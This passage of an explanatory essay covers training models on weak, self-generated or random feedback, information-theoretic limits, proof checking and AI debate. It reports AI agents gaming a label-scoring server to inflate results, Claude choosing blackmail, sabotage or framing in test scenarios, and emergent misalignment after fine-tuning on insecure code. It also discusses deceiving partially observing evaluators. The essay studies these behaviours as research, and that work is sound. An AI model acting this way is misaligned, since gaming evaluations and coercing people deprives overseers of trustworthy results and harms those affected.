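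Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right, so the researchers measured how far agreement exceeds the level expected from their accuracy alone. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, they are halfway from 82% to complete agreement, and their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the models' confidence.

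Students gained more from training when they were less similar to their teacher beforehand, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy, since a student that starts well below its teacher has more to gain. After adjusting for the accuracy gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but was still unlikely to be due to chance.

The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% before training to 82.5% afterwards, compared with 79.2% for their teachers and 86.3% for models trained on correct labels. To see where the improvement came from, Goel and colleagues looked at questions that either the teacher or the model trained on correct labels got right, but not both. When only the teacher was wrong, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so it often used its own knowledge instead of copying the teacher. When only the teacher was right, the student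 was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge acquired from the teacher. Some of this may be luck, because a second model trained on correct labels would also get some of those questions right.

If both explanations are correct, the two terms in the bound for pretrained models, I(T;P) and I(T;S|P), both contribute to the student's accuracy. The usual ceiling, which is the accuracy of a model trained on correct labels, is then too low. If a student answered correctly whenever either the teacher or that model did, it would be right 89.2% of the time and would recover more than the whole gap between them.

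Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies developed them. If this continues, AI students may learn less from AI teachers, and AI judges may overlook errors they share with the models they assess. The evidence is correlational, because nobody has found a way to make models less alike without also changing their abilities. It also concerns only AI models, so it doesn't show that people and AI systems increasingly make the same mistakes.

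### Claude agents search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents, all copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, look for better ways to train a student from weak labels. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred.

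Two of the researchers first spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 of it in five more days, for about $18,000.

Several of the agents' methods combine the teacher's labels with what the student already knows. One of them, which recovered 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of examples and then applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the student initially gives answer A an 80% chance of being the better one, but the teacher picks B and is right about such cases 60% of the time. The probability of A is then

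0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%,

so the student trains on a label that still favours A. Another method, which recovered 0.75, keeps only the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's own representation of the data.

However, the score of 0.97 overstates what a weak teacher can achieve alone. The agents had no direct access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that used those labels to calculate the gap recovered. Every score therefore gave them some information about the labels. Some agents changed one prediction at a time and inferred the correct label from whether the score went up. Others tried many random starting points for training and kept whichever scored best.

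The agents also found ways to avoid using the teacher. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. But even an honest agent learns from the correct labels when it keeps the methods with the best scores. People supervising a superhuman system wouldn't have a server with the right answers. Burns and colleagues had reduced this problem by setting aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks while they developed their methods.

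Results on new tasks are better evidence, although the researchers could adjust the methods' settings for each task. The agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap when judging mathematical answers and 0.47 when judging computer code. Their second method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse for code. It relied heavily on the student's initial judgments, which were much less accurate for code.

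The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data about which answers people find helpful. The result improved by 0.5 points, which was within random variation. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it was the Bayesian method that had recovered 0.78, so the test doesn't show how the method that reached 0.97 would have done. Wen and colleagues attribute the result to the student's initial preferences between answers, which were too weak to correct many of the labels. They had asked the model to choose between A and B immediately, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have drawn out more of its knowledge.

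## Training with little or no information in the feedback

The weak teachers in these experiments made many mistakes, but their labels still carried information about the correct answers. Other researchers have removed nearly all of that information by training models on their own labels or on random rewards. If a model could improve only through the information in its feedback, such training should teach it nothing about the target.

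Under the bound for pretrained models, a model that has made poor use of its pretraining can still improve when the feedback adds no information to what it already has. In that case, I(T;S|P) is zero and the limit becomes I(T;P). Where some feedback is necessary, a few bits may be enough to pick out a behavior the model already has.

### Labels that a model makes up itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, fine-tuned pretrained models on true-or-false labels that the models had generated. Their method searches for the set of labels with the highest score

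U = α Σ log P(label i | question i, all other labelled questions) − number of contradictions.

P is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to a label after reading the other labelled examples, and α sets the weight of this term. The sum is high when each label is easy to predict from the rest. The penalty for contradictions helps exclude trivial solutions, such as labelling every claim true.

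Suppose the claims are that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests, and the reverse of each. There are four ways to label these claims true or false without contradiction. The model assigns the highest probability to the labelling in which honesty and correct code are more harmless, so the method selects it. The opposite labelling, in which lying and cheating are more harmless, is just as regular. The method can reject it only because the model has already learned what "harmless" means.

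There are far too many possible labellings to try them all. The search starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks a question, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, mostly early on.

The resulting labels were nearly as useful as correct ones. After training on their own labels, Meta's Llama 3 models judged solutions to school math problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% after training on correct labels. On Alpaca, a collection of paired chatbot answers, they matched the majority of four human judges 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for models trained on labels from single judges. They also correctly identified which of two blog posts a man had written 79.7% of the time, compared with about 60% for people.

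The researchers then used 5,000 comparisons labelled this way to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. Another Anthropic reward model gave it about the same average score as an assistant trained with the company's human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

A further result, 90.9% on Lin and colleagues' questions about common misconceptions, is weaker evidence. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, point out that the rule against contradictions was based on the correct labels for this data set. It required two answers to the same question to get the same label exactly when their correct labels matched. The model therefore needed only one more bit to label all the answers to a question, however many there were, and recognizing one blatantly false answer would supply that bit.

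Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which they expected the method to fail. The model was told to judge which of two poems was better, but not that the correct answer was always the one that mentioned the sun. It did no better than guessing. The model surely had the concept of a poem about the sun, but nothing in its instructions indicated that this concept was relevant. Even a few correct labels would probably have helped.

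### How much the search contributes

The elaborate search may matter less than what the model already knows. Shrivastava and colleagues put a few examples with random labels before each question. These examples show the model the form of the task but give no information about the answers. Adding them recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between accuracy without examples and accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within 1 point of its score with correct labels.

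Some of the original gap may have been an artefact of the first study's prompts, which ended in a stray space that led Llama models to predict a number next. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the search. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

Correct labels helped more when there were more of them. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, models trained on correct labels gained about 10 points. Models that kept generating their own labels gained less, gained nothing, or fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test the original search at this size, but they suggest that models learn something new in larger training runs, while smaller runs mostly bring out existing abilities.

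### When another pattern is more prominent

A model's own labels may also follow a pattern that nobody asked for. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on political statements whose factual accuracy was unrelated to their political leaning. Although the task was to identify the accurate statements, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The only exceptions combined many separate directions in the model's internal activity.

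The effect of a distraction seems to depend on how prominent it is to the model. When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two math solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) suggests why the same approach can succeed on mathematics and fail on politics. It treats the pretrained model as an inductive bias, under which a coherent set of answers has a short description. Correct arithmetic follows a few rules, so it probably has a short description. But sorting statements by party may take a shorter description than sorting them by accuracy, because the accuracy of each statement can depend on a separate fact.

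Learning is also difficult when one kind of example is rare. Canavan and colleagues tested whether models could distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training on examples that were at least 99% safe. No method that learned from these examples ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. A method that learned from correct labels on a much easier task reached 87% with a large Llama model, but only 67% with a small one.

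The study tested a variant of Wen and colleagues' search that takes less compute, so the original might do somewhat better. But people would most want such methods when they have no correct labels, and Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure could then go unnoticed.

### Rewards from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested even less informative feedback in *Spurious Rewards*. Developers often train models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. The researchers replaced this reward with worse ones when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. The table shows how much its accuracy rose on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems.

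| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Only the random reward carries no information. The format reward teaches a convention that affects the score. The wrong answers were the model's most common answers to questions where those answers were known to be incorrect, so they still resembled its usual output.

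The same random and wrong rewards left the accuracy of Llama and OLMo models roughly unchanged or lowered it. Even for Qwen, the gains shrank on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems are too recent to have been in its pretraining data. There the flawed rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

Shao and colleagues attribute part of the effect to Qwen's tendency to write its reasoning as code, without running it. Before training, Qwen did this in 65% of its answers and was right in 60.9% of them, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training on random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. If accuracy had stayed the same for answers with and without code, a rise to 90% would have added about 8 points to the overall score. Even with code in every answer, the score would have been 60.9%, compared with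 the roughly 71% that random rewards produced. So the model must also have become more accurate on answers with code, answers without it, or both.

In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping as the reason random rewards can favour some habits. Clipping limits how far one update can change a word's probability. Suppose the algorithm stops reinforcing a word once its probability has risen by 20%. A word that starts at 2% reaches the limit at 2.4%, but a word that starts at 90% never does, because its probability can't reach 108%. Random rewards push both words up and down equally often, but the limit blocks upward pushes only for the rare word, so common habits can become more common.

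*Reasoning or Memorization?*, a 2025 reply, instead attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the test problems had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have leaked, Qwen improved steadily only with correct rewards. Random rewards gave small and unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers instead of correct ones made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends this explanation, hypothesizing that training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

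A third explanation in the review is that clipping is too weak to provide a signal, and that random rewards help models that are already strong, including some outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also objects that researchers had found contamination in Qwen only for test sets such as MATH-500. This does little to answer doubts about the MATH-500 scores themselves, since a leaked test set is enough to inflate them.

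The starting score is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several such papers, including this one, with official results, and argue that training should at least beat a good prompt. The original researchers' follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, found that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 19.4% without any training. Much of the improvement from random rewards may therefore have been achievable by changing the prompt alone.

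*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. But none of the explanations requires the random rewards to contain any information about mathematics.

The wording of a task can also supply information about which behaviour to produce when the reward supplies none. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of text. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a math problem.

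### Narrow training and broad changes in conduct

Feedback can also select among ways of behaving, and the result may be bad. In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers that contained code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models went on to write insecure code and also behaved in toxic ways when asked about unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and it was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model.

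Secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational material, so the flaws alone can't explain it. A plausible explanation is that pretraining had linked unexplained sabotage with other bad conduct, and that training on the examples brought out this whole pattern. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) offers some support. It compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models, including models with emergent misalignment, with the same neurons in the original models, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining.

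In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) obtained a broad change in the opposite direction. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime, and it did so in 22% of cases on average. The rate fell only to 15% after training on 30 million tokens (word fragments) of examples in which an AI behaved well in similar situations. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%, and with 85 million tokens of such examples it fell to about 1%.

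The researchers matched that last result with just 3 million tokens of a different kind of data, conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The model never faced a dilemma itself in these conversations, so it must have applied something from advising others to its own conduct.

The advice contained a lot of information about what Anthropic wanted, because Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%. The experiment therefore shows that a model can apply what it learned to situations very different from those in its training, but not that training can work without information about the desired behavior.

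Kutasov and colleagues think the original misconduct came from gaps in safety training, which left the model to rely on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, including from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI another name. Further training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and in others such gains persisted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic also reports that alignment training generalizes better when the model is first taught the content of its behavioural guidelines.

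OpenAI got less encouraging results from a similar experiment, described in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* It trained a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic chat and agent tests, the choice of documents made little difference. The two companies used different models and documents, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

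Success on a test can also be misleading. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its score improved but its behavior in separate audits did not. The rules "behave well in situations like this one" and "behave well" lead to the same actions in the training examples, and the training apparently selected something closer to the first.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team similarly says that alignment training as a whole "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice data. The researchers found that data by comparing many data sets and measuring the results, which they could do because they had tests of the conduct they wanted. Without such tests, developers have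 little assurance that their feedback has selected a good disposition, even if the model has one for training to bring out.

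## What the inequality leaves out: computation and checking

Mutual information does not measure how hard something is to compute. If a signal determines the answer to a question, it carries all the information about that answer, even if working the answer out would take a thousand years. This helps explain how a model can improve by training on labels it generated itself.

The number 3,233 is the product of two primes, 53 and 61. The number determines the primes, so telling someone what they are adds zero bits, but most people would need many trial divisions to find them. Similarly, the axioms of arithmetic already determine which theorems follow from them, so a proof adds no Shannon information for a reader who knows the axioms. The reader can still learn a great deal from it, because hardly anyone could have worked it out alone.

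### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information for an observer with limited abilities. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. The uncertainty about the target T that remains after seeing S is

H_V(T|S) = the smallest average of log2 1/f(T|S) that any rule f in V achieves,

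where f(T|S) is the probability that the rule gives to the true value of T. H_V(T) is the same quantity for an observer who sees nothing. The usable information is

I_V(S→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|S).

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose somebody tosses two fair coins and writes down both results, and the question is whether they match. The written pair carries 1 bit of Shannon information about the answer. But an observer who can read only the first result has no usable information, because the chance of a match is 1/2 whichever way the first coin lands. If a helper reads both results and writes "match" or "no match" in the first position, the usable information rises from 0 bits to 1, while the Shannon information stays at 1 bit.

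Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages as their main example. An intercepted message may fully specify an opponent's plans, yet be useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Decryption only processes the message, but it makes the plans readable. Processing can therefore increase usable information, even though, under the data-processing inequality, it can't increase mutual information.

Linear probes, simple rules that predict an answer from a model's internal activity, roughly measure usable information with V limited to linear rules. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain a lot of information about an answer but little usable information if it encodes the answer in a complicated way. This may be why new probes in the experiments by Burns and colleagues were more accurate after a model had trained on a weak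 teacher's labels, although the labels also added some information.

### A defence of the inequality

None of this refutes the data-processing inequality, which concerns Shannon information, because Xu and colleagues measured a different quantity. In a blog post, Lydia Nottingham accepts the critics' challenge as "basically factual" but argues that it misses the point because it overlooks the information that enters through the choice of processing function.

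One of Nottingham's examples comes from a paper by Pimentel and Cotterell, who describe a processing step that subtracts the true average from each data point. The result is more useful than the original data to an observer who does not know that average. But the step requires knowing the average, so it brings in side information. A pretrained language model also brings in side information when it turns a sentence into a more useful representation, because it learned to do this from a large amount of other text.

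Nottingham makes a similar objection to the encryption example. Someone who tries every possible key gets many meaningless outputs and one real message, and can't recognize the message without knowing something about the language. This objection is right for many ciphers, but not for RSA, the public-key cipher that Xu and colleagues describe. They assume that the observer has the public key, which includes a product of two large primes. Anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. In a toy version with the number 3,233, trial division would be enough to find them. The instructions for trial division are the same for every key, so they contain no information about this key or this message. Only the amount of computation required prevents the observer from reading the message.

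An apparent gain from processing can have two sources. The function may contain side information, which the feedback-only bound omits. Or the function may carry out a computation that the observer lacks the resources to do, in which case the bound is correct but we can infer little from it about what the observer can do.

### Structure that computation creates

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) begins with a paradox about AlphaZero, which learned to play chess at a superhuman level without any human games. The rules of chess and the training algorithm both have short descriptions. Since deterministic processing can't add Shannon information, the trained network seems to contain almost none beyond those descriptions and any random numbers used in training. Yet the network takes up megabytes and plays far better than someone who knows only the rules.

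Their solution is to measure what an observer with a limited computing budget can learn from data. Among all programs P that run within the time limit and assign probabilities to the data X, take the one that minimizes

length of P + average of log2 1/P(X).

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of further bits needed to specify the data given the program. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first term epiplexity and the second time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the patterns the observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

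Computation can increase both. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, the output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy. But to an observer who can't reverse the generator, it looks like almost a million random bits, with hardly any pattern to learn.

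Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule set each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The models received the first row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits can specify any of them. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted the result, and there was little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because the result was effectively random to them. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computation, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The amount of learnable structure therefore differed greatly between the three rules, although they were equally short and ran for the same number of steps.

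The order of the data also mattered. In one experiment, models learned from records of chess games that gave either the moves and then the final position, or the final position and then the moves. Both versions contain the same Shannon information, but the second is harder to predict because the model has to infer which moves could have led to the position. With enough computation, the models extracted more structure from the second version.

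This work weakens the argument that computer-generated data can't teach a model anything, but it doesn't show that such data teach a model what people want. Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to a particular task. A model could train on cellular automata for years without learning anything about human preferences. Computation can only help a learner reach conclusions that its data and inductive bias already support.

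### Training on one's own output

The first version of Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, used the inequality to argue that a model can't become more intelligent by training on its own output. Let P be the true distribution of the data and Q_t the model after t rounds of training. If each new model learns only from samples of the previous one, then P → Q_t → Q_{t+1} is a chain, and

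I(P; Q_{t+1}) ≤ I(P; Q_t).

The inequality holds if nothing else reaches the new model. But it limits the model's information, and a model can give better answers without new information. If a model answers each of many yes-or-no questions correctly in 60% of its attempts, a majority vote among 101 independent attempts is right about 98% of the time. If developers train the model to give the majority answer immediately, its accuracy on these questions rises to about 98% without any outside data.

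The same paper proves that repeated training on finite samples tends to reduce the diversity of a model's output, and treats this as degeneration. Losing diversity does harm a model that should write varied stories. In the voting example, though, the entropy of each answer falls from 0.97 bits to about 0.14, and the model improves because it gives fewer wrong answers. Voting is also risky because it strengthens whatever answer the model already favours. If the model is wrong in 60% of attempts at a question, it will be wrong in 98% after training.

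Zenil has since revised the paper and retitled it *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. The earlier version held that collapse follows if the share of outside data in each round shrinks to zero. According to the revised version, the cumulative effect of the corrections from outside data matters more than whether that share shrinks to zero. To see why, suppose each model exactly reproduces its training mixture, so a round with a share α of real data multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they shrink to zero, but only 1% of the original error is left after 99 rounds. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. Real models also add sampling errors in every round, which this calculation ignores.

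The earlier version also claimed that searching for short programs that explain the data could escape the data-processing inequality. The revised version withdraws this claim and says such methods also obey the conservation of information. Their advantage is that they may find an explanation other methods would miss.

Suppose a program accepts exactly one of 1,024 passwords, and three learners each have a copy of the program. The copy determines the password, so each learner has all 10 bits of information about it. A learner that can run the program 100 times finds the password in about 10% of cases, and one that can run it 1,024 times always finds it. The third might find it at once by analyzing the code. The inequality gives the same bound for all three. Zenil also uses a search example and concludes that the inequality is not "a method-selection theorem".

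The paper's experiments used 48 artificial environments, each generated by a short program. Every method saw the same 16 observations and predicted what came next. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, was right 54.4% of the time. A method that averaged the predictions of all candidate programs consistent with the observations was right 74.8% of the time. Because short programs had generated the data, this method had an inductive bias that suited the data, as well as more ways of using the evidence.

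In a second experiment, a learner that trained repeatedly on its own conclusions ended at 53.8% accuracy. A learner whose predictions were independently checked reached 99.0%, and one that could choose what to check reached 100%. All three agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so that kind of agreement is poor evidence of improvement. But the checks revealed new facts about the hidden program, so at least part of the improvement came from new Shannon information. A check can also help without adding Shannon information if its result follows from rules the learner already has.

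### Checking a proof one could not have found

Confirming that 53 times 61 is 3,233 takes one multiplication, but finding the two factors from 3,233 alone takes many divisions. When checking is this much easier than solving, a weak judge can supervise a much stronger system.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification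 of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also reports computer checks that confirmed the result, including checks of a later, 76,000-line version.

The program that checks a Lean proof applies fixed rules of logic and needs no insight into prime numbers. It could never have found the proof, and it outputs a single bit. These limits don't make its verdict less reliable, and it doesn't matter whether whoever wrote the proof is honest. People still have to confirm that the formal statement says what they intended and that the proof adds no unwanted assumptions, but this takes far less work than checking the proof themselves.

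The claim that a supervisor can't train a system more capable than itself is false for mathematics. A developer can reward a model for every proof that a proof checker accepts, and the checker will be just as accurate when the model has surpassed every mathematician.

### Debate

Most questions don't come with a formal proof. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The idea comes from interactive proofs, in which a checker with little computing power questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Debate adds a second prover that argues against the first.

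Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 170 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If she truthfully gives 95 for the numbers up to 500, she has to claim 75 for the rest, where there are only 73. Bob disputes the second count, and Alice must divide that range in the same way. After about ten divisions they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can settle the dispute with a few additions and one easy test, without counting the primes.

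With this kind of procedure, debate can settle far more questions than the judge could alone. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. Irving and colleagues show that debates with a polynomial number of turns can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that such debates can decide all the problems within their reach in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem.

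The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. It also replaces the human judge with an algorithm that we can choose to suit the problem and that makes no mistakes about the final, simple question. We can't choose how a human judge reasons. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and say that whether debate works with people is an empirical question. Their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, could be false for some subjects or some judges.

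Their one experiment used a classifier as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from only a few of its pixels. When two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose pixels selectively but couldn't lie about their values. This condition matters because debate can't replace missing evidence. As Irving and colleagues point out, nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never revealed. In that case the judge lacks the information, and the data-processing inequality is the relevant limit.

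### Flaws that neither debater can find

A dishonest debater can also exploit limits on computation. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument that works only if all 100 of its claims are true, and exactly one is false. Bob knows there is a mistake, but finding it would take too much computation. If the rules require Bob to pick the false claim, he will usually pick the wrong one and lose. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in early experiments with human debaters.

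*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem with a protocol in which an honest debater can win with limited computing power. However, the debaters must write out a complete argument that a person could check, instead of concentrating on the one point in dispute. For a large piece of software, they would have to explain every part of the code.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's task. Alice divides her argument into claims, and Bob only has to say how probable each one is. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, Bob can give each of the 100 claims a 99% probability. He is right on average, and if Alice doesn't know where the mistake is either, she can't reliably find a probability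 to challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average without needing much more computing power than Alice.

An honest Alice can win, but only if her argument is stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of its claims don't overturn the conclusion. An argument that needs 100 independent claims to all be true is unstable, because lowering each claim's probability from 100% to 99% lowers the conclusion's probability from 100% to about 37%. An argument that needs only most of 100 tests to succeed is much more stable. The protocol rejects a correct answer if all the arguments for it are unstable, which makes debate less useful but doesn't allow false answers to win.

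The original proof defined stability incorrectly, using probabilities conditional on other claims. The July 2026 version corrects this by limiting changes in the probability of each claim considered alone.

### No proof checker for values

Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent human judgment as an oracle, a source that answers any simple question put to it. Their guarantees are relative to those answers, so if the human judge is systematically wrong about some simple question, a perfectly conducted debate can lead to the wrong conclusion.

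This is a minor problem in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof against exact rules. Nobody has written comparable rules for what people value. Zenil notes that AlphaZero could improve by playing against itself because the rules of the game always determine the winner, and that open-ended subjects have no equivalent way to judge results.

Debate can still help with the factual parts of a decision about values. In another example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, which the judge can check. Bob could also point out that the judge is giving too much weight to a flattering photograph, and the judge might agree. But if the judge still prefers the wrong destination after hearing every relevant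 argument, neither debater can cite a rule that shows the preference is mistaken.

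## Limits that hold: different targets, same feedback

A traveller who picks Alaska by mistake gives the same feedback as one who would enjoy it more than the alternative. A system that learns only from such feedback can't tell the two travellers apart, however much it receives. Most of the error floors discussed so far disappear once a learner can combine many labels or draw on its pretraining, but this one remains until the learner gets a different kind of evidence.

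### The two-world argument

A target is identifiable if no other candidate target would produce the same distribution of feedback. Suppose that two targets, t₁ and t₂, fail this test because

P(S | t₁) = P(S | t₂)

for every possible body of feedback S. Imagine one world in which t₁ is the true target and another in which t₂ is. A learner that sees only S receives the same feedback, with the same probabilities, in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If the targets require different answers to a share D of questions, each answer the learner gives to one of those questions is wrong in at least one world. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to at least D, and the higher of them is at least D/2. This reasoning produces the floor in *NL-PAC* and also underlies Theorem 5 of Rodriguez Dominguez. A learner that tosses a coin to choose between t₁ and t₂ has an average error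 of exactly D/2 in either world, so the floor for two targets can't be any higher.

The number of bits in the feedback doesn't determine whether it can identify the target. If the target is a ten-digit binary number and the feedback only ever reveals the first nine digits, it carries nine of the ten bits, but no amount of it will reveal the last digit. But labels that each carry a small fraction of a bit can reveal the whole answer if there are enough of them and their errors are independent.

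For a pretrained model, the argument applies to the feedback and the side information together. If together they don't distinguish the two worlds, the learner's inductive bias determines which target it learns, and that target is right in only one of them. Nobody can use the feedback to check whether it is the right one, because both targets fit the feedback equally well. A check requires an observation that would differ between the two worlds.

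Some ambiguities do no harm until circumstances change. Somebody who always walks to work through a park may like the park or may just want the shortest route. A robot guide should choose the park in either case, until a shorter street opens. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how many different rewards can explain the same behaviour in one environment but predict different behaviour in another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists observations from additional environments among the remedies. Here, the walker's choice after the street opens would show which reason was correct.

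### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study people who compare an AI system's actions without seeing everything it did. Their starting point is a standard model of choice in which a person prefers the first of two runs with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂)),

where G is the return, or total reward, of a run. If people choose the first run 73% of the time, its return must be higher by 1. With full observation, unlimited comparisons therefore determine all returns up to a constant, which makes no difference to any decision.

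A person who sees only an observation o, such as a log file, has to guess what happened. Let B(s|o) be the probability they give to the sequence of events s. They then judge the run by its average return under this belief,

Σ B(s|o) G(s).

The feedback depends on G only through these averages, so adding a function whose averages are all zero leaves every comparison unchanged. Lang, Foote and colleagues prove that a return function fits the feedback if and only if it equals the true one plus a constant and a function that has zero averages and is itself a sum of rewards for individual states. They call the set of such functions the ambiguity.

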